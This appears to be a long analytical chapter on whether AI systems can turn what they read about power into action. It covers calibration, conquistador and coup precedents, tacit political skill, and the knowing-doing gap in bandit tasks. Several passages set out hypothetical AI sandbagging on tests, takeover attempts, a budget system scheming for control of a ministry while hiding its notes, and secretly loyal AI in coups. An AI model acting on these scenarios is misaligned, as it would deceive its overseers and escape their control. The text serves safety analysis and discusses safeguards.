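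Overconfidence gives overseers some protection, because a rash attempt is more likely to fail and a failure can alert them. Barkan and colleagues apply this to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model wants to score 40 out of 100 and believes it can answer 80 questions, but can actually answer only 50 of those. If it picks 40 of the 80 at random and tries to answer only them, it will get about 25 right, and the unexpectedly low score may reveal the sandbagging.

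That protection is limited, since a system that recognized its poor odds might not have made the attempt. If 30 copies of an agent each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there would be a 79% chance that at least one succeeded. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

Calibration would matter much less for a system so capable that almost any takeover attempt would succeed. Carlsmith argues that classic arguments about AI takeover depend heavily on imagining such a system. For a weaker system, the decision to try depends on how likely failure is and how bad it would be, and an error about either can change what it does.

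### Reading the documentation and testing the environment

An agent can check facts about its own situation instead of relying on what it learned in training. The hospital's agent can read the purchasing policy to find its spending limit, run a command that lists its permissions, and place a small order to see who has to approve it. This works well when somebody has written the fact down or a harmless test will reveal it, and it makes the age of the training text much less important.

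Agents apply general knowledge less well when the fact they lack is their own ability. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' conditions, agents could explore all the code before estimating whether they would succeed, but could not run or change it. Given one task the agent would complete and one it would fail, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the first a higher chance of success 62% of the time, Opus 4.5 64% and Gemini 53%; guessing would give 50%. Telling agents to look for bugs in the finished work reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple statistical correction based on past results removed nearly all the average error, but the agent could not use it to identify which tasks it would fail.

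Training can do more. Reinforcement learning already records which attempts succeed, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used those outcomes to train an agent's confidence at each step. That confidence became a reliable early sign of whether the agent would complete the task. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence, at least on tasks where a program can score the result.

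Some facts about power are also risky to test. If the agent requests wider permissions, the IT department learns that it wants them. To find out who would shut it down, the agent might have to do something that makes a person want to shut it down. If it treats a real hospital as a simulation while checking whether it is one, patients may go without gloves.

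## How an AI system's position differs from that of human power-seekers in history

An agent that understands its own situation still has to decide which lessons from its reading apply to it. Nearly everyone who has sought power has had one body, a few decades of working life and the ability to own things. Political writers rarely mention these facts because their readers share them. An AI system does not share them, so advice that was sound for a prince or a general may be wrong for it.

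### The conquistadors as a precedent

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, describes three cases in which small forces won without overwhelming technology or a large share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo offered them in response to doubts that an AI system could take over the world without those advantages.

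Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlan, in a revolt, and returned in 1521 for the final assault, which he won with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured the emperor in an ambush. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

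Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of the conquistadors' success. Steel, horses and guns helped, but armoured men could still die, and in several of Afonso's battles the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have taken Mexico, though they would have known the country far better than he did. He attributes the rest to diplomatic and strategic cunning. The conquistadors judged well whom they could win over and which promises they could break, and he guesses that they had learned this from earlier conquests. He infers that an AI system with a similar advantage over its opponents could win without unlimited powers of persuasion, and perhaps without any new physical technology.

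Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was responsible for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded part of this and added that his lesson might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the concession and said his original claims were correct.

His troop estimates partly support his argument. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Even if disease had removed nine in ten of the defenders, they would still have outnumbered Cortés's troops by a hundred to one. But an epidemic kills commanders as well as soldiers, and an army that has lost most of its officers may have much less than a tenth of its former strength.

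Before reading a nineteenth-century history by William Prescott, Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find, and later reported the results in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded from Prescott's account that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at more than 10%, and possibly more than 50%. This suggests that disease may not have been necessary, but a plan with a 10% chance of success would be a poor one to copy.

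Before setting out to conquer the Incas, Pizarro interviewed Cortés, who had conquered Mexico. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened there and walked unarmed into Pizarro's ambush. This is some evidence that second-hand knowledge of power can be very useful, although Pizarro also had more than twenty years of his own experience in the Americas. An AI system that learned from books would have less of an advantage, because its opponents can read the same books.

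Historians have questioned the premise of this debate. Dyck (2024), reviewing eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, considers it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. He thinks scholars who ask this are following the conquistadors' own accounts, and he criticises the tradition that Prescott founded. In the newer histories, peoples such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to further their own political goals, and local leaders often initiated the alliances. Stefan Rinke, one of the reviewed historians, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. These historians also reject popular explanations based on disease, so they do not fully agree with Barnett.

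If they are right, the conquest of Mexico is mainly an example of one side in a quarrel taking on an outsider as a partner and later being unable to remove it. Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI, where people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. But the Spaniards could break treaties with their allies partly because more Spaniards kept arriving. An AI adviser would have to turn on its allies while running on a computer that one of them probably owned.

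### Five maxims and what they assume

Suppose copies of one AI model help a finance ministry draft the national budget, and the system tries to gain lasting control over government spending. Its training text contains plenty of advice for a human minister with the same ambition.

One maxim is that rulers need a coalition they can reward. In selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, a leader stays in power by keeping a winning coalition, the people whose support is essential. Its members come from a larger selectorate, the people who have some say in choosing the leader. The LessWrong forum post *selectorate theory* lists rules for leaders, which include keeping the coalition small, having many possible replacements for its members, controlling revenue, and paying supporters just enough to stop them rebelling. Suppose the coalition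 has 50 members, the selectorate has 1,000, and a challenger would pick his own 50 at random. A member who helped the challenger would then have a 5% chance of a place in the new coalition, so even modest pay can keep members loyal.

The budget system has no money of its own, cannot appoint anyone, and cannot make a promise that a court would enforce. It could favour a friendly department by assessing its spending request generously, but only until the ministry noticed. The ministry could also switch to another developer's model. The system is therefore less like the leader in this theory than like a supporter whom the leader can easily replace.

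Machiavelli advised princes to rely on their own arms. He warned in *The Prince* that mercenaries will not die for their pay, and that troops borrowed from an ally leave the prince in the ally's power if they win. Human leaders have sometimes succeeded without following this advice, as Cortés did with an army that was about 99% allies' troops. But the budget system has no arms of its own. The ministry or a cloud company owns the computers, and the developer usually controls the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To have something like its own arms, the system would need copies running on machines that its overseers could not find or switch off, and those machines would still need electricity and repairs.

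A third maxim is that reputation deters rivals. A minister who once ruined a colleague for crossing her may never need to do it again. This works if rivals know she was responsible, expect to deal with her again and cannot easily remove her, and if she stays long enough to benefit. If ruining the colleague loses her 12 units of goodwill and then prevents the loss of one unit a month, she comes out ahead only if she remains in office for more than a year. A ministry may replace its AI model sooner than that, and whether a successor's gains would matter to the old system depends on the old system's goals.

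A reputation for revenge would also be dangerous for the budget system, because the ministry could have it retrained or switched off. A reputation for reliability would serve it much better. Officials who trust the copy that handles transport will probably trust the one that handles defence. But if they caught one copy cheating, they would suspect every copy. The system could also use the ministry's reputation. Kokotajlo thinks Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences partly by claiming to represent a powerful state.

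The advice to strike while opponents are divided assumes that a power-seeker can approach one faction without another finding out, and that the opportunity will pass. Copies of the budget system could negotiate with every department at once, which no minister could do, but the ministry could log all the conversations and compare what the copies had promised. The system would not age while waiting for a quarrel, though its owner might retire it before the next budget.

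Division can also protect the people an aspiring ruler wants to control. A commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* pointed out that the Spaniards were much less successful against the Maya, whose power was already fragmented. Cortés found allies among the Aztec empire's discontented subjects, but he also benefited from the empire having a capital to capture. If government departments used models from several developers, the budget system would face AI rivals too, and the departments could use those models to check its work.

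The fifth maxim is that legitimacy makes ruling easier, since people who accept a government's authority mostly obey it without coercion. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher who studies coups, gave an example of rulers who lacked legitimacy. After a military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that the new rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson also said that leaders who dismantle democracy from within usually need plausible justifications that supporters can rally behind.

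An AI system cannot stand for election or inherit a throne, and few people would accept its claim to rule. But the budget system would not need to make that claim if people accepted the minister's authority and she signed whatever the system drafted.

### What weakens an AI system and what strengthens it

An emperor who doubted a general's loyalty could have him watched, but could not put him through the same temptation a thousand times. The developer of the budget system can do this with copies of the model. If the model would betray the ministry in one of every thousand realistic tests, 3,000 independent tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This protection fails if the model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. Developers can also retrain a model they distrust, whereas an emperor could dismiss or kill a disloyal general but not change his ambitions.

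Poor memory is another handicap. A conspirator has to remember what she told each person, often for months. A system that keeps no memory between sessions would have to leave notes where overseers might find them, or rely on each new session to work out the same plan again. *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI systems depend on vulnerable centralised infrastructure.

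An AI system can be copied, which gives it an advantage that no human conspirator has had. If a plot needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of informing on it, the chance that nobody does is 36%. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so the chance that 50 copies all stay silent could be much closer to 98%. This similarity would also help investigators, who could learn a lot about the other 49 by studying one. Copies with different instructions and information may disagree, so a plotter could not assume that they would coordinate.

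Speed helps an AI system less in politics than in research. Suppose winning over a department takes 40 exchanges, each with an hour of drafting and a two-day wait for a reply. Instant drafting would save 40 hours out of nearly 82 days, or about 2%. Working in parallel would save far more time, because the system could negotiate with 20 departments in the time one would take.

The budget system would also start inside the institution it was trying to control. Cortés had to fight, bargain and lie his way to the emperor's palace, while officials would give the system their draft plans and ask for its advice. The officials might withdraw that access as easily as they had granted it, unless they had come to depend on the system's work.

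### Followers who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, all of whom have some power to refuse. The report treats people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on rulers throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader replace these people with systems that obey only the leader.

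Davidson's account of how coups work shows why this could matter even if AI replaced only part of an army. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that the main task in a military coup is to make soldiers expect it to succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most will side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes more credible, and a minority can win even if most soldiers privately prefer the old government. Plotters may also gather the senior commanders, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects.

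With an automated army, a plotter might not need to persuade anyone. Davidson told Filan that the plotter might need only 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In that case, a rule that military robots do nothing when orders conflict would let the coup succeed, even though the rule may seem cautious.

In an April 2025 report, Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. Forethought expects that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if each were as computationally efficient as a human brain, and that a system could do at least a month's thinking in a day. These are projections about systems far more capable than those that existed when the report was published.

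If the projections are right, selectorate theory would be a less reliable guide for a human ruler, because machines would do much of the work that rulers have had to reward people for doing. An AI system seeking power for itself would benefit only if the machines served its goals. Forethought mentions that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and rule until they take power themselves. Machiavelli's warning about borrowed troops applies well to that leader, whose army would ultimately obey whoever had trained it or pursue its own hidden goals.

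Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards would restore the ability to refuse. Militaries could buy systems from several independent developers, require several people to approve orders to large groups of weapons, and install off switches that do not depend on a neural network's judgement. An AI system that had learned from history how commanders win over their troops would have learned little about how to get past these safeguards.

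### Whether autocracies are easier to capture

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI system would find a dictatorship easier to take over than a democracy. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema interview with Gardels, he says that no democratic revolution toppled a Roman emperor, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, whoever controls that person controls the empire. Harari describes autocrats as extremely paranoid and therefore relatively easy to manipulate, and he expects AI to learn to do this easily. In a democracy, the system would have to influence far more people, because courts, companies, voluntary associations and local officials make many decisions without asking the central government.

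In a separate talk, Harari said this kind of takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion. He said all it still requires is for the people higher up to trust the algorithm enough.

His argument about concentrated power fits the conquests well. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and for a time gave orders through him, while the fragmented Maya had no such ruler to capture. His claim about paranoia is less convincing. A ruler who distrusts everyone might run three competing models and act only when they agree, or refuse to use AI at all. Chronicles also favour successful courtiers, just as they favour successful challengers.

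Comparing AI with a scheming courtier also leaves out methods of control that work only on AI. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's book, observes that nobody can send an AI to the gulag. But a ruler with access to the weights could delete the system or retrain it to pursue different goals. A dictator who rents a model from a foreign company could do neither and would be in much more danger.

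Democracies could lose some of their protection without changing their constitutions. If courts, ministries and newspapers all relied on the same model, decisions that seemed independent could share the same hidden bias. It would then be much easier for an AI system to gain power than Harari's comparison suggests.

### Misleading lessons or correctable ones

These differences may mean that what a model learns about power from text will often mislead it. The maxims leave out the assumptions that make them true. A writer advising princes, for example, had no reason to mention that a prince's rivals could not edit his motives. If a model had learned from hundreds of biographies to make its rivals afraid, it might act on that lesson and be switched off. Lessons about whole societies may have the same problem. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel argues that modern democracies arose and lasted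 under an unusual set of conditions that may not hold in future.

On a more optimistic view, a capable system can correct these lessons, because text also describes how its position differs from that of human power-seekers. Kokotajlo's post and Forethought's report are public, and technical manuals explain who controls a server. History also offers closer comparisons than Cortés. In 1250, soldiers whom Egypt's rulers had bought as slaves killed the sultan, and they and their successors ruled the country for more than 250 years. Like the budget system, they had entered the government as somebody else's property and gained influence by being useful. A model that looked for comparable cases might learn more from these soldiers than from the conquistadors, though nobody could copy the soldiers or retrain them overnight.

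The information needed for many corrections seems to be available, but its quality varies. A model can learn from many real cases what happens to ministers who lose their allies, but it has mainly arguments like Forethought's, which may be wrong, about what happens when an army consists of copies of one AI system. It would also have to notice during its work that a familiar lesson did not fit, without anyone asking it to compare itself with Cortés.

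Experimenters could test this by running the budget system repeatedly in the same simulated ministry and changing one fact each time. In one run, officials might be able to read the system's notes. A system that could correct what it had read to fit its own position would then abandon a plan that needed secrecy. In another run, the ministry might plan to replace the system within a month, and it would then abandon a plan that needed a year. If it kept following the plan that had worked for a human minister, its knowledge of how AI systems differ from people would not be guiding its actions.

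## Political skill that is not written down

A model may be able to correct a lesson that does not fit its position, but only if somebody wrote the lesson down. Several twentieth-century thinkers argued that the most important part of politics is never written down.

Their argument applies well to a whip, the party official who has to know before a vote how each member will vote, and change some minds if the party is short of votes. For example, a whip whose party has a small majority might use an AI agent to draft messages and keep the tally for a controversial planning bill. One member tells her, "I'll look at it again over the weekend", and she marks him down as a no. She may be unable to explain why, and she didn't learn it from a handbook.

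### The case against books

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott divided knowledge into technical and practical, much as Ryle separated knowing facts from knowing how. As Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, people can memorise technical knowledge from a book and apply it mechanically. Practical knowledge exists only in use. A master cannot teach it, but an apprentice can acquire it through continuous contact with someone who constantly practises it. On this view, the whip learned her job by following another whip around for years.

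In a footnote to a 1947 essay, partly republished online as *Rationalism in Education* (2015), Oakeshott describes intelligent civilians who joined the wartime army. They had little difficulty learning the technique of command, with help from booklets such as *Advice to Young Officers*. But he says they always remained at a disadvantage beside regular officers, who had been educated in the feelings of the profession as well as its practices.

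This is one man's observation, and regular officers also had more years of practice. Even by his account, the civilians could still command despite their disadvantage. An agent that handled votes as well as a wartime civilian led a company would be very useful to the whip, and would worry anyone concerned about AI systems gaining influence.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, asked in a 1957 BBC talk called *Political Judgement* what politically gifted people have that others lack. In the text that the *New York Review of Books* later printed, Berlin (1996) compares Bismarck with the Emperor Joseph II of Austria, who was probably better read but much less successful. Berlin thinks Bismarck could combine many fleeting, overlapping details into a single picture of how particular people would react, without consciously applying any law of history.

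Berlin also considers a statesman in a crisis who asks specialists to collect similar cases from the past. They would not find many, and what those cases had in common would be too general to help. He concludes that there are few laws in politics and that "skills are everything".

Berlin's argument is strong against a science of politics made of general laws, but weaker against a language model, which can respond to many details of a new case at once and does not have to reduce past cases to what they have in common. He also says the political gift resembles that of novelists such as Tolstoy and Proust, who exercised theirs in writing. Literature was one of the two largest subjects in the Harvard library collection described earlier, so if he is right, a model's training text may contain many examples of the gift. But reading them may not be enough to acquire it, since many people have read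 Tolstoy without becoming great statesmen.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge, much of it local. A ship's captain, for example, crosses the ocean by the general rules of navigation, then hands over to a pilot who knows the currents and sandbars of one harbour. Scott also observed that workers can bring an organisation almost to a halt by following its rules exactly, because its ordinary operation depends on habits the rules leave out.

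The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but can't say how they do it.

### Why some knowledge stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because it is secret, because they don't realise others need it, or because they haven't noticed it themselves. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on having a certain kind of body. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society. Cycling through traffic requires it because the rider has to know what drivers expect, which differs between countries.

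*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example of the relational kind. Scientists who built an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above an electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential. People could copy the habit without understanding it, and the explanation became widely known only later.

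The whip's skills can be sorted roughly in the same way, though most of them are mixtures.

| Skill | Main kind of tacit knowledge | Why little of it reaches text |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Relational | Whips keep their methods private or have never noticed them |
| Knowing whom a minister trusts | Relational | Her staff know, but have good reasons not to say |
| Reading a room | Somatic | It relies on seeing and hearing people, and on sensing their tension |
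| Timing a threat | Collective | It relies on a shared and shifting sense of what people will tolerate |

Relational knowledge often reaches print eventually, through memoirs, leaks and public inquiries. Lacking somatic knowledge is a handicap for an agent that sees only a transcript, but cameras and microphones could reduce it, and Collins does not regard it as the main obstacle for machines. Much political business also now happens by message, where the human participants can't see each other either.

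He considers the collective kind much harder. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which a soldier can perform correctly by repeating the same movement, with a greeting, which has to change with the situation. A greeting that suits one place can seem hostile, mad or foreign in another. Threats also have to fit the situation. A wavering member may hear a warning when the whip says "I would hate to lose you", but one who has just resigned from the government in protest may hear an insult or a joke.

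### Patterns that no author stated

Training text includes records of people exercising power, such as the Enron emails, as well as advice about it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models with print and internet search, as technologies that give people access to information others created and also allow it to be reorganised and transformed. A model might therefore extract something from thousands of political messages that none of their writers put into words.

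For example, an archive might contain messages from 300 members who said they were "minded to support" a bill, along with lists showing that 200 of them later voted for it. Learning that about two thirds of members who use the phrase vote for the bill would improve a model's predictions of how such records continue, even if nobody had ever written this down. If 12 members then used the phrase about a planning bill, the whip could use what the model had learned to estimate that about eight of them would vote for it.

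Polanyi's own example, recognising faces, supports this reply. Computers now do this very well, and they learned it from large numbers of labelled photographs without a programmer telling them how. People's inability to state a rule therefore doesn't prevent a machine from learning it. But the photographs contained everything the machine needed, whereas a transcript of a party meeting leaves out the glance between two members from which the whip knew they had made a deal. A model can learn an unstated pattern only if the data contain some trace of both the cue and the result.

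Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and merely behaving as if one followed it. He set three conditions for it, which Budding illustrates with a network that names the city where a tourist attraction is.

1. The inputs and outputs have meanings. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" clearly do.
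2. When several inputs share a meaning, a single component of the network produces the right output for all of them. A network that had memorised each question about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail. Davies calls this condition causal systematicity.
3. Those inputs share some property that sends them to that component.

Davies thought that neural networks of the kind used in language models could not meet the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity that varies with its context, so "coffee" may not have the same pattern in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Modern language models represent words as lists of numbers and give similar lists to words with similar meanings. She argues that this similarity is enough if it leads to the same processing.

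For the second condition, she relies on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside GPT-J, an early open model. After they changed where the model located the Eiffel Tower, it generally gave the new location even when the question was reworded, and most unrelated facts did not change. One would expect this if a single component handled all the wordings.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over when the fact was worded differently, and some affected unrelated facts. Another team found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues may not have located the component that stores the fact.

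"Tacit" means much less here than it did for Oakeshott. Every guidebook gives the location of the Eiffel Tower, and GPT-J's knowledge of it is tacit only because nobody can read it off the network. Budding has a good case that a network can hold a rule without storing it as a statement, but her evidence doesn't show that any network has acquired a skill missing from books. To test that, researchers could look for a component that responds to all the polite phrases members use to refuse. If altering it changed the agent's tally for every one of those phrases, the agent would have tacit knowledge of refusals in Davies's sense.

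### Learning through talk alone

Collins's other work offers some support for language models. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argued that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but that an individual can learn the language without such a body, gaining what he calls interactional expertise. Collins, a sociologist, had acquired it himself, since he could discuss gravitational waves with physicists without being able to do their research. *Faking versus making* describes a test in which physicists sent the same questions to Collins and to a physicist. Other physicists who compared the two sets of answers could not reliably tell which were Collins's.

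Collins distinguishes this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Someone who talks fluently about lasers and mirrors still can't build a detector. The two abilities are much closer in politics, because a large part of a whip's work is talk. But members listen to the whip partly because she can arrange a committee seat or a visit from the prime minister, and an agent that talked exactly like her couldn't offer either.

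According to Collins and Thorne, talk has limits even as a way of learning to judge. They recall a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. One physicist said its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but all the physicists chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, noticed subtle oddities of style, and recognised a tired kind of attack on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgements mainly through conversation in small, closed groups. Collins had spent years among them but still lacked a general apprenticeship in physics, and language models have no access to those conversations. A party whip's ability to tell a real rebellion from grumbling may come from equally private conversations.

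Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written evidence, such as how rarely other physicists cite a journal. They object that a purely statistical test would rule out every radical new idea. Their objection seems too strong, because the physicists also held the author's obscurity against him, and one admitted that doing so risks missing "an unknown Einstein".

They expect models to start learning from speech soon, but doubt that more speech would be enough. People learn in an ordered series of groups, from school to a specialist apprenticeship, while a model would learn from whatever recordings its developers could collect. Recordings of her party's private meetings would be the most useful to the whip's agent, but few members would agree to be recorded.

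Collins and Thorne's main experiment used the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching to the third. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. They got a yes from all 20 models they tried in April 2025. The ten people whose answers they analysed all considered that survivors might prefer a goat.

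The comparison is less clear than it looks. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human answers, including a bare "yes" and a bare "no" from people who may have ignored the apocalypse, as the models did. They had also just explained the ordinary puzzle to the participants, which may have made the new detail stand out as a clue. Later models may do better, though Collins and Thorne would attribute that to people writing about the puzzle online.

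Collins and Thorne explain an earlier improvement in the same way. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the standard answer even when the doors were made of glass, but its later answers took into account that the contestant could see the car. However, Collins also invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which gives away where they are, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit that they are puzzled by how it did this. Unless somebody had already written about a similar version, the result is some evidence that the model could reason about a case it had not read.

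The apocalypse result still illustrates a mistake that would matter to a party whip. A junior ministerial post is a valuable offer in most years, but not when the government is likely to fall next month. An agent that had read about hundreds of successful job offers might offer the post even then.

### Missing skill and missing information

Arguments about unwritten politics often combine two things an agent may lack, general skill and local information. Suppose a member promises to look at the bill again over the weekend. An agent that takes him at his word lacks a general skill that might help in any parliament. If it doesn't know that his brother owns land the bill would open to building, it lacks information that is useful only in that parliament, and that a brilliant whip newly arrived from another country wouldn't have either.

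Scott's harbour pilot has both. If he moved to another port, he would have to learn where its sandbars were, but would probably learn faster than a captain who had never piloted. Berlin tells a story, which he does not vouch for, about the prime minister Lord Salisbury. When asked what principle he used to decide whether to go to war, Salisbury replied that he decided whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky. Anyone near a window can check this morning's weather, which nobody would expect to find in a book.

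An agent can often look up local information, as the hospital's agent could with its spending limit, or ask someone for it, such as asking the whip which colleagues the member listens to. When an agent lacks this kind of information, what it can access matters more than its training text.

An agent that asks whom the minister trusts can reveal what it is after, as it can by requesting wider permissions. Members tell the whip things over a drink because they expect her to keep quiet, and they may not tell a program that logs every message. The agent also has to decide whom to ask and how much of the answer to believe. That may take some of the skill that books leave out, so an agent without this skill can end up short of information as well.

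### Comparing models with practitioners

The case against books also assumes that experienced people have good judgement, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on thousands of forecasts by political experts and found that simple statistical rules were more accurate. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues found in 2024 that campaign professionals were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade the public. A whip may do better than either group, because she quickly learns from every vote where her tally was wrong, while most forecasters and campaigners get much less feedback.

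Researchers could compare whips and the model directly on several hundred votes by individual members, all cast after the model's training ended. Before each vote, the whips and the model would estimate the chance that the member supports the party. Each estimate's score would be its squared distance from the result, counting a vote for the party as 1 and a vote against as 0, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% would score 0.04 if the member voted with the party and 0.64 if he voted against it.

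In the first round, everyone would work from the same written file. The whips would come from other legislatures, so they could not draw on private knowledge of the members. If they clearly beat the model, that would support Oakeshott, because they would be getting more out of the same information. If the model matched them, its training text would seem to contain enough of this particular skill.

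The second round would bring in the members' own whips, with all their contacts, and let the agent send questions. If the agent had matched the outside whips in the first round but fell behind here, its main problem would be a lack of information. If its questions then closed most of the gap, an agent could get the missing information by asking. A further round that gave everyone video of party meetings would show how much depends on judging the mood in the room.

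It is easier to test whether an agent can forecast a vote than whether it can change one. Researchers could test its timing of threats and offers by randomly choosing, for each doubtful member, whether the whip follows her own plan or the agent's, and then comparing how many members come round under each. An agent might predict votes as well as any whip and still win over fewer doubtful members. That result would fit Oakeshott's view that someone can learn a good deal about politics without learning to practise it.

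## From a correct judgement to the matching action

A builder's AI agent applies for permits at a town hall where any of three officials can approve an application. So far it has written only to Adams and Brown. It concludes that it should find out how Clark responds, but then sends the next application to Brown. The agent understood its position and reached the right judgement, but did not act on it.

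The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model judges correctly what to do and how often it does it. If the agent judged correctly on 90 applications out of 100 and acted correctly on 30, its gap would be 60 percentage points. This figure can mislead, because an agent that always judges and acts wrongly has a gap of zero. It therefore also helps to measure how often the agent acts wrongly after judging correctly.

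### Choosing among buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a paper first released in 2025, measured the gap in a bandit task. The player chooses again and again among options whose average payoffs it does not know, so it has to balance using the best option so far against trying others that may be better. A standard rule, known as upper confidence bound, gives each option a score:

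score = average payoff + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of choices the player has made so far, and *n* is the number of times the player has chosen this option. The second term is a bonus for options the player knows little about, and it is infinite for an option the player has never tried. The player then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the builder's agent has sent 12 applications.

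| Official | Applications | Approvals | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| Brown | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| Clark | 0 | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks Clark. If she refused two applications in a row, her score would fall to 1.62, and the rule would go back to Brown, whose score would by then be 1.65.

Schmied and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemma2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They told the largest to write out the rule for scoring the buttons, calculate every button's score and act on the scores. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers counted its reasoning as right if the button it scored highest really had the highest score. This happened about 89% of the time, though the paper's figures range from 87% to 90%. In those cases, the model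 pressed the best button only about 24% of the time. About 64% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, and the rest of the time it pressed some other button.

One response in Schmied and colleagues' paper shows how this happened. The model gave every untried button an infinite score and wrote that it would explore these later. It then wrote that green, with a score of 1.47, had the highest score, and pressed green. The action matched the model's conclusion, so the failure in this case came earlier, between the calculation and the conclusion. Wang (2026) draws a similar distinction in the title of a study of agents playing simulated poker, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*.

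The researchers also told the model explicitly that infinite scores always beat finite ones, and the results were similar. A badly worded prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Ignoring the rule does not always lead to much worse results. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, the larger models did better than the rule, because the rule uses many of its presses to try different buttons. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that agents trained to imitate the rule came to outperform it by exploring less. But Schmied's model was instructed to follow the rule and had correctly worked out what it required, so its choices still show a failure to act on that calculation.

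### What practice changed

Schmied and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the two smaller models, letting them reason before each press and rewarding them according to the payoff. Before training, the smallest model tried about 40% of the buttons in a ten-button game. Afterwards it tried about half, or about 70% when the researchers also rewarded it for each button it pressed for the first time. It also earned more. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model are less clear. According to the main text it improved, but according to an appendix the untrained model did better in the same comparison.

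According to the paper's abstract, this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is indirect, because the gap figures come from the 27-billion-parameter model, which did not receive the training. The smaller models had struggled even to calculate the scores.

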